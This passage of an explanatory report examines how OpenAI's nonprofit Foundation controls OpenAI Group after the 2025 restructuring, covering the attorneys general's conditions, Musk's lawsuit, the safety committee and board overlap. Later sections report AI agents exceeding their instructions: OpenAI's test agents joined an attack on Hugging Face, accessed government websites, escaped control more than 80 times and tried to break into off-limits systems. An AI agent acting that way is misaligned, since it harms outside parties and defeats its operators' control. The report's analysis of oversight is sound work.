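The California memorandum also required both organizations to keep their headquarters in the state, subject to their directors' legal duties. Much of its preamble is about jobs, economic growth and tax revenue in California, which have little to do with a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. But the requirement also helps preserve the state's authority, which depends on the nonprofit doing business or holding assets there.

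Not for Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to the mission. It regretted that OpenAI Group's directors could weigh profit against the mission when deciding, for example, what to lobby for. The nonprofit had also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* judged the conditions weaker than the nonprofit's former control, under which decisions were, at least in theory, free of profit pressure. It added that OpenAI's scandals under that control showed how little it had guaranteed.

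Both assessments can be right, because they use different starting points. The attorneys general preserved much more of the nonprofit's authority than OpenAI's first proposal would have, but less than the nonprofit had held since 2019. Their intervention also did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than to preserve the profit caps.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring but did not endorse it. His agreement was conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate and leaving out nothing material, and he reserved all his legal rights. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safety practices.

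### Musk v. Altman

Musk, as a private donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and argued that the money was for charitable purposes. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use donated assets for their intended purpose. He also accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and Microsoft of aiding the breach, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

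Musk asked Bonta's office for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The office refused in April 2025, so he had to rely on his own claims. His lawsuit was potentially more dangerous to OpenAI than the negotiations with the attorneys general. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

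The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Given when he sued, his claims could succeed only if the harm came after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he first understood in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. The court found that, years before he sued, he knew or reasonably should have known about OpenAI's shift toward profit, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

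The court therefore did not rule on the main legal questions, which were whether Musk's donations had created an enforceable charitable trust and, if so, whether OpenAI had breached it. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business OpenAI had formed with Microsoft, and CBS News reported testimony that the business had created value for the nonprofit. The verdict did not settle whether the professors were right. It also resolved little about the restructuring, which OpenAI completed more than a year after Musk sued. No court has ruled on whether the nonprofit received a fair price or whether its directors were right to approve the deal.

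Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the following months, his company xAI took a trade secrets case against OpenAI to that court. For the charity case, International Business Times still reported only his promise to appeal. Before a court could decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.

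## What control the nonprofit holds after the restructuring

Since October 28, 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group by choosing its directors, approving certain major changes and overseeing safety. It no longer manages OpenAI's business itself. Its powers come from OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and unpublished contracts between the two organizations.

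### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Under the memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to any amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. This gives his office time to go to court but no power to veto the amendment.

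The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with OpenAI Group's other investors. Not For Private Gain cites a clause in the certificate that lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote, staff and other investors could not reach a two-thirds majority without Microsoft or the Foundation. With Microsoft they would have 74% of the votes, only about seven percentage points more than they would need.

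Investors who won such a vote could remove a director they thought cared too much about the mission, and this might make the remaining directors more cautious. But the investors could not choose the replacement, because the Foundation would appoint one.

### Changes that need the Foundation's approval

OpenAI Group must have the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
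- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares with a vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

These rights stop investors from voting away the Foundation's powers or creating rival shares to outvote it, but they do not let the Foundation run the company. OpenAI Group can raise money, set prices and sign cloud contracts without the Foundation's approval. A stock market listing would need that approval only if it involved one of the six changes. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

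Investors can block some changes as well. Delaware law generally requires shareholders to approve a merger or an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, so investors could reject a sale the Foundation wanted. But the published terms give no single investor a veto like the one Microsoft held before the restructuring.

The Foundation can also use OpenAI Group's research, models and employees without paying, as far as it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two organizations disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. These rights could matter a great deal if the Foundation wanted to check the company's safety claims itself.

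### Safety and security decisions

When OpenAI Group's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Shareholders cannot remove this rule without the Foundation's approval, because it is in the same article of the certificate as the mission.

Suppose OpenAI Group has a model that would earn $5 billion in its first year but might help people write malicious software. Directors who weighed the income against the danger would break the rule. But directors could still justify releasing the model by arguing that its benefits to the public outweighed the danger, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor, because both arguments are about the mission. The rule forbids them to consider the income but doesn't require a particular decision, and it would be hard to prove that the income had influenced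 them.

The wording of the mission also affects how much the rule protects. A scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that OpenAI had dropped the word from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The change probably has little legal effect, because the directors' duty refers to the mission in the certificate, which is to benefit all of humanity, and a dangerous model would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI Group must also publish the charter, whose principles include long-term safety. Still, the word would have helped a director who wanted to delay a model.

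The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require OpenAI Group to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Normally, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee can overrule that decision. This gives directors a much less drastic option than dismissing a chief executive, since they can stop one product without putting the whole company at risk.

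The limits of the committee's power are unclear. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the certificate does not define "safety and security". The California memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain could not tell, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

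The memorandum explicitly mentions halting a release but not halting a training run or a test inside the company. The committee also oversees safety practices during "model development", so it can probably demand changes before a model is finished. But if the company resisted, it and the committee would have to argue about what the unpublished documents allow.

The committee also needs to know what the company is doing. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and receives the information that board's directors regularly receive. That helps only if management tells those directors what they need to know, and the old board's main complaint about Altman was that he had not done so.

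### Directors who serve on both boards

Eight people sat on the Foundation's board when the restructuring closed, and seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's because the committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The committee's other members may serve on both boards.

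In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He was one of the AI safety researchers whom the old board had considered as a director before the 2023 crisis. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had originally said that an existing director would leave the company's board, and the California memorandum refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit. Christiano was a new appointment, but he clearly meets the condition as the Delaware Department of Justice described it, which requires two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board.

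Two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards that July. If nobody left, the Foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom were also directors of OpenAI Group.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's own board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. If the committee delayed a product, it could hurt a customer that relied on it, though the companies' purchases do not prove that either man is biased.

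### When profit and mission conflict elsewhere

In all other decisions, OpenAI Group's directors must balance competing interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation must. The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations protects a director's decision if it is informed, free of personal interest and one that a person of sound judgment could approve.

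Suppose OpenAI Group could offer a free tutoring service that would reach 100 million students and lose $1 billion a year. The law would probably let its directors approve the service because it would spread the benefits of AI, or reject it because it would cost shareholders too much. Under the old operating agreement, which put the mission first, they could not have rejected it simply to protect investors' returns.

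Few people could challenge the decision in court, because only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the company, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of shares. If OpenAI Group goes public, the statute lowers the threshold to 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Many more investors could then sue, although most would presumably care more about profit than the mission. The Foundation could also sue as a shareholder, but it could replace the directors without going to court.

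The attorneys general could not sue just because they would have balanced the interests differently, but they could act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain gives the examples of Foundation directors keeping company directors who undermine the mission, and of a safety committee approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California could also enforce its memorandum in a San Francisco court. The Foundation is the party that signed the memorandum, so the state would most naturally make the Foundation use its own powers over the company.

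Students who would have used the tutoring service could not sue to enforce the mission, and neither could OpenAI's former employees.

### The Foundation's stake

The funding round of March 2026 probably diluted the Foundation's original 26% stake. If the $852 billion valuation included the $122 billion of new money, the existing shares were worth $730 billion, or 85.7% of the total. The Foundation's percentage would have fallen in proportion if it bought no new shares:

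26% × $730 billion / $852 billion = 22.3%

| | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of OpenAI | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Foundation's share | 26% | 22.3% |
| Value of that share | $130 billion | $190 billion |
| Other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes | 90% | 86% |

Shares issued to staff or in acquisitions would reduce the percentage a little further. The estimate is consistent with Not For Private Gain's figure of "close to $200 billion" in September 2026. Bracy in July and Stokel-Walker in November still gave the Foundation's share as 26%. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so they were probably repeating the October 2025 percentage.

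The Foundation's right to appoint directors would be the same whether its stake were 22%, 5% or zero, because its Class N shares are separate from the common stock that makes up that stake. Bracy warned prospective investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. Selling would weaken its position slightly, because without common stock it could not vote against the removal of a director. Other shareholders could then remove one with two-thirds of their own votes instead of 86%.

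The nonprofit's control did not depend on its economic stake before 2025 either, when it reportedly held about 2% of the business. The restructuring changed what the nonprofit earns as the company grows. Previously, it would have received every additional dollar once all investors had reached the profit cap. It now receives about 22 cents of each dollar at any valuation, before counting its warrant.

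The warrant may return to the Foundation some of what it lost. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, which gives the Foundation more equity the further the share price is above that set price when the warrant expires after 15 years. If only the price at expiry counts, the Foundation would earn nothing from the warrant if the shares rose rapidly and then collapsed. That would somewhat weaken the argument that the warrant rewards speed over caution, but the Foundation would still benefit from a very high share price in 2040.

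The new stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason not to be cautious. If its committee halted a major model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could have spent on health research and other charitable work. The certificate forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests in such a decision, including the Foundation's. But a director could be tempted to treat the Foundation's grants as part of the mission and so count the lost money anyway. Under the old structure, the same fall in value would have cost the nonprofit very little unless OpenAI was already close to the caps.

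### November 2023 under the new rules

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that the events of November 2023 could "in theory" happen again. The process would have to be different, because the chief executive now works for OpenAI Group, whose board would have to vote on the dismissal.

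That vote requires two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, under bylaws adopted in October 2025. Before then, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) bases this on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. Schizer was testifying for OpenAI's opponent, but the threshold is probably right because OpenAI's lawyers could check it against the bylaws.

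The new rule would have made it easier for the 2023 board to dismiss Altman. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all employees, so only D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have counted, and any two of them could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. However, OpenAI Group could not have such a board today, because half its members would be employees.

The rule makes it harder for OpenAI Group's board, as it stood in September 2026, to dismiss Altman. The board had nine directors, assuming nobody had left, and Altman was the only employee among them. Six of the other eight would have to vote against him, whereas a simple majority of the whole board would be five.

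The Foundation might still be able to get around the two-thirds rule. Suppose seven of its eleven directors want to dismiss Altman: the two who serve only on its board, and five of the eight outside directors who serve on both boards. Dismissing him at OpenAI Group takes six of those eight, so they are one vote short. But if the Foundation still decides by simple majority, the seven could first remove one of the other three outside directors from the company's board. Five of the remaining seven votes would then be enough to dismiss him.

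The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman would also determine what they could consider. If they dismissed him over safety, they could consider only the mission. But WilmerHale found that the 2023 dismissal was about trust. If they dismissed him again over trust, OpenAI Group's directors would have to weigh the damage to shareholders. Toner's argument that destroying the company could serve the mission would no longer be enough to justify their votes. As directors of the Foundation, the same people could still put the mission first when deciding whom to keep on the company's board.

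Many of the pressures of November 2023 would remain:

- **Staff** could still threaten to leave. They now own ordinary shares without a profit cap, so they would have even more to gain from protecting the company's growth.
- **Microsoft** could again offer them jobs. The October 2025 agreement left it in a better legal position to continue the work, but it would lose a great deal on its own stake if OpenAI collapsed.
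- **New investors** could refuse to provide more money until they were satisfied with the leadership.
- **The Foundation's own wealth** would fall with the share price, which was hardly a concern for the nonprofit in 2023.

The directors' position has improved most clearly in computing. OpenAI can buy capacity from Amazon and other suppliers, so Microsoft alone could no longer halt OpenAI's work. But the directors would still need enough staff to stay, and neither the Class N shares nor the memoranda give them a way to ensure that.

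### Whether the control is real

Few critics dispute that the Foundation has these powers. They mainly doubt that its directors would use them against a company that most of them also direct. One of these directors might approve a profitable plan at OpenAI Group after balancing the interests, then have to judge at the Foundation whether the plan betrayed the mission. If it did, the Foundation might have to remove the director's colleagues, or even the director, from the company's board.

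Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles apart. If most of them were loyal to the company first, the power to replace its board would be "effectively meaningless". The Class N shares would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report that companies commonly use such voting rights to "entrench the power of founders".

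Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". That is hard to verify from outside, although the full board expressed confidence in him after the WilmerHale review. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law who had defended the 2023 directors, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she also said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" because so many directors serve on both boards.

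OpenAI replies that the overlap is deliberate, intended to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success "advance together". It calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and argues that owning shares aligns the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth. When it announced the revised plan in May 2025, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's control of the business "will not change".

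The experience of 2023 partly supports OpenAI's case for the overlap. The old directors were badly informed about the company and misjudged how its staff would react. People who attend the company's board meetings should know more, but OpenAI could have achieved much of this with observers, as it did for Kolter and Christiano. The argument about incentives is weaker. A nonprofit with a duty to the mission is most useful when commercial success and the mission conflict, and a large shareholding then gives it a reason to side with the company.

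In July 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, to which Bracy belongs, urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's listing or set conditions on it until the company explained the risks of nonprofit control to investors. Bracy argued that the Foundation could put the mission ahead of the share price, which could hurt shareholders at any moment.

The coalition's warning is legally sound, although the coalition wants regulators to slow the listing and so has reason to make the Foundation sound dangerous to investors. The warning does not contradict the other critics, because the same directors can have the power to halt OpenAI's most profitable model and be very unlikely to do it. A determined board could use the Foundation's control without permission from Microsoft or any other investor, but that control is weak because most of the directors also run the company, they appoint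 their own successors, and outsiders can see little of what they do.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore gave a separate trust the power to choose some of its directors.

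Five trustees run Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and hold special Class T shares on its behalf. Because it is a purpose trust under Delaware law, the trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of managing it for particular beneficiaries. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones.

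By November 2026, when Anthropic went public, its board had seven seats. Stokel-Walker reported from the company's prospectus that the trust can appoint and remove four directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can decide who fills the other three seats.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
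| Financial interest of the body that oversees the company | Shares worth about $190 billion | None for the trustees |
| Who can outvote ordinary investors | The Foundation on appointing directors | The founders on general matters |
| Explicit power to halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | Not clear from the prospectus |

The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, because it chooses the whole board and can halt a release. The trustees choose only part of the board, but they are better placed to choose independently because the company's value does not affect their finances. Neither arrangement gives ordinary investors much influence. Anthropic's founders have a guaranteed majority of the general votes, while Altman's position at OpenAI depends on directors the Foundation can replace.

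The trust's independence depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Changing the arrangement would require substantial agreement among several parties, so outsiders could find it hard to correct a poor choice of trustees.

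If Anthropic's board faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, provided that dismissal took only a simple majority. They would not need to persuade the founders or outside investors first, but staff with valuable shares could revolt as they did at OpenAI. A dispute over a single dangerous model might be harder to handle. Frazier did not recall seeing any explicit requirement that Anthropic's management defer to the board on releasing such a model, so the directors might have to rely on their general authority over management, including the power to replace it.

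## How the nonprofit has used its control since October 2025

In its first year, the Foundation had several occasions to use the powers it kept in the restructuring. The clearest evidence that it used them is testimony from the chair of its Safety and Security Committee that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September 2026 and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions probably cost the company money, but it announced them as its own, and the role of the Foundation's board is unclear.

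### The committee's requests to delay models

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about the two requests on May 12, 2026, during the Musk trial. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that the committee's questions and requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

As a defendant, OpenAI benefited from evidence that its safety committee worked. But its records could have exposed a false claim, so there is little reason to doubt that the requests happened.

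It is harder to tell how much the committee's two requests for delays mattered, because neither their dates nor the models involved are public. The committee gained the power to delay releases in 2024, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported, so it may have made one or both requests before the restructuring. Delaying a minor model by a few days would have harmed the company far less than delaying a flagship by months. The lack of pushback may mean that management respected the committee, or that the delays did little harm.

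Days after the restructuring, Kolter said that the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's existence (Fortune, 2025).

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit does not have to do research to supervise the company. But the committee is made up of a few part-time directors, and without staff of its own it has to rely largely on the company to tell it whether a model is safe.

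### The Foundation's grants

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's announcements concern grants and community programs. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of its stake of nearly $200 billion. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the law would require a private foundation to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. The Foundation's wealth is in shares that are not yet listed on an exchange, which may explain part of the gap.

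One smaller decision directly affected investors. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, also founding partners, appeared to be contributing company money. The Foundation bore the full cost of its own contribution. If OpenAI Group had paid instead, its other shareholders would have borne about 78% of the cost.

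### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The important question for the nonprofit's oversight is who decided to keep testing after earlier warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, days before the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

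OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. But employees made these decisions, and it is not clear that any director heard about them in time. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it. The committee could have learned of the earlier incidents, but the staff who noticed the first signs in May did not understand what the signs meant.

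The committee had a clearer role afterward. OpenAI (2026) said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee." The company then published a report criticizing its own conduct. The committee exercised real authority in overseeing the review, but this did not require it to oppose the company's commercial interests. By early September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

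### The pauses of August and September

On August 7 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and voluntarily informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, Fortune (2026) reported. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September.

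Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. On September 28 it said it was also delaying GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | Who announced or described it | Known role of the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Two requests to delay a model, before mid-May 2026 | Kolter, under oath | The committee made them |
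| Review of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | The committee oversaw it |
| Astra's delay and the August training pause | OpenAI | Unknown |
| The September training pause | OpenAI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's delay | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Unknown |

Management most likely made the last three decisions, since it normally decides unless the committee overrules it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August decisions as things "we" did and mentions neither the board nor the committee. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

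The committee may still have had some influence. Kolter's testimony suggests that managers had learned to expect its questions, and they might have held back a model they could not defend. The committee could also have privately asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to reveal in its first annual report on the mission, due in late October 2026, when and how the committee had used its authority.

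The August pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for safety. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development when a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and European law, and left that commitment out. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the second framework, so the company paused under the Preparedness Framework, which carried less legal risk. Anthropic had weakened a similar promise in February, which gave OpenAI an excuse to do the same.

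Even so, OpenAI judged Astra by standards it was still writing. The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI still had not added them by September 1, when it declared that Astra had reached that level and was safe enough to release. The evidence for release included a test, designed and run by OpenAI itself, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. The committee could have insisted that OpenAI finish the standards first, but it is unclear whether it tried.

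OpenAI also had commercial reasons for restraint. Customers do not want agents that ignore their instructions, and another attack could have led to lawsuits and new regulation. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra was less costly because OpenAI had released Astra only weeks before. Altman had publicly joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

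The pauses are therefore evidence against the claim that investors' interest in rapid growth always prevails at OpenAI. They are much weaker evidence about the nonprofit, because there is no sign that it had to overrule management. It is also unclear whether any investor objected.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 gave the Foundation a second director who does not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general had required two such directors, and the appointment came about seven weeks before their deadline.

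From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in his work there from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

Christiano's views on risk suggest that he would support a costly delay. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that AI could soon escape human control, catastrophically and permanently. He put the risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the steps companies could take. He also said that his joining the board neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and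 that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

A board made up mostly of OpenAI Group's directors picked Christiano, one of the industry's better-known critics, but he has only one vote on the committee. In 2024 its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. If all four remain and the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the vote of one of the other three to order a delay.

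### The campaigners' report card

A year after the restructuring, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its legal duties and its agreement with California. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent", and dismissed Christiano's appointment as a last-minute step that looked like public relations. The attack on Hugging Face may well have hastened the appointment, but his vote counts the same regardless of the board's motive.

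The campaigners' most serious evidence concerns business dealings that came to light in Musk's lawsuit:

- About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in it.
- Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

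The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes alone do not show that anyone improperly influenced a contract or that OpenAI overpaid. But directors who own part of a supplier may gain when OpenAI buys more computing, and a long pause in training could reduce how much it needs. This matters especially for D'Angelo if he is still on the safety committee.

The campaigners also criticized OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presented the counterargument that specialists who work alongside the engineers can act on warnings directly, whereas warnings sent to a central team may go no further. It also credited OpenAI with disclosing the agents' escape, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

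OpenAI presents its governance more favorably. The Foundation said that Christiano's appointment built on its commitments to the attorneys general, and that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthened its oversight. The campaigners wrote that it had never been realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so they were unlikely to judge the company generously. However, their facts about the board and the contracts do not depend on that opinion.

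### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability."

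According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a community or a considerable number of people.

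Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the Foundation and OpenAI Group would owe $400,000 in total, although a court could count violations differently. Changing its practices and giving up profits could cost OpenAI far more.

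By naming the Foundation, Bonta is trying to hold the charity responsible for how the company tested its models, though neither claim directly accuses the Foundation's directors of neglecting their duty to the mission. He is also asking a judge to impose safety measures, some of which the Foundation's committee could probably have required on its own.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

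Bonta had political reasons to act after such a public failure, but suing carried a risk for the state. AI companies in California raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Fundraising and the planned listing

Bracy wrote that by July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, compared with $852 billion in the March funding round. In September Not For Private Gain cited reports that the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner.

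If the Foundation's special shares stay as they are, new shareholders will not be able to choose directors. A listing would mostly change investors' informal influence.

| Source of influence | While OpenAI is private | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| New money | A few large investors can negotiate conditions | Buyers on the exchange cannot negotiate individually |
| Staff shares | Staff depend on occasional tender offers | Staff can sell on the exchange, subject to any waiting period |
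| Reaction to a board decision | Investors respond in private or at the next round | The share price responds within minutes |
| Information | OpenAI chooses most of what it publishes | Securities law requires regular disclosure |

SoftBank made $20 billion conditional on a restructuring, which no ordinary buyer of listed shares could do. Large funds could still press for changes before the listing, when OpenAI will want the highest possible price. If they asked for weaker nonprofit control, the Foundation would have to decide whether to agree.

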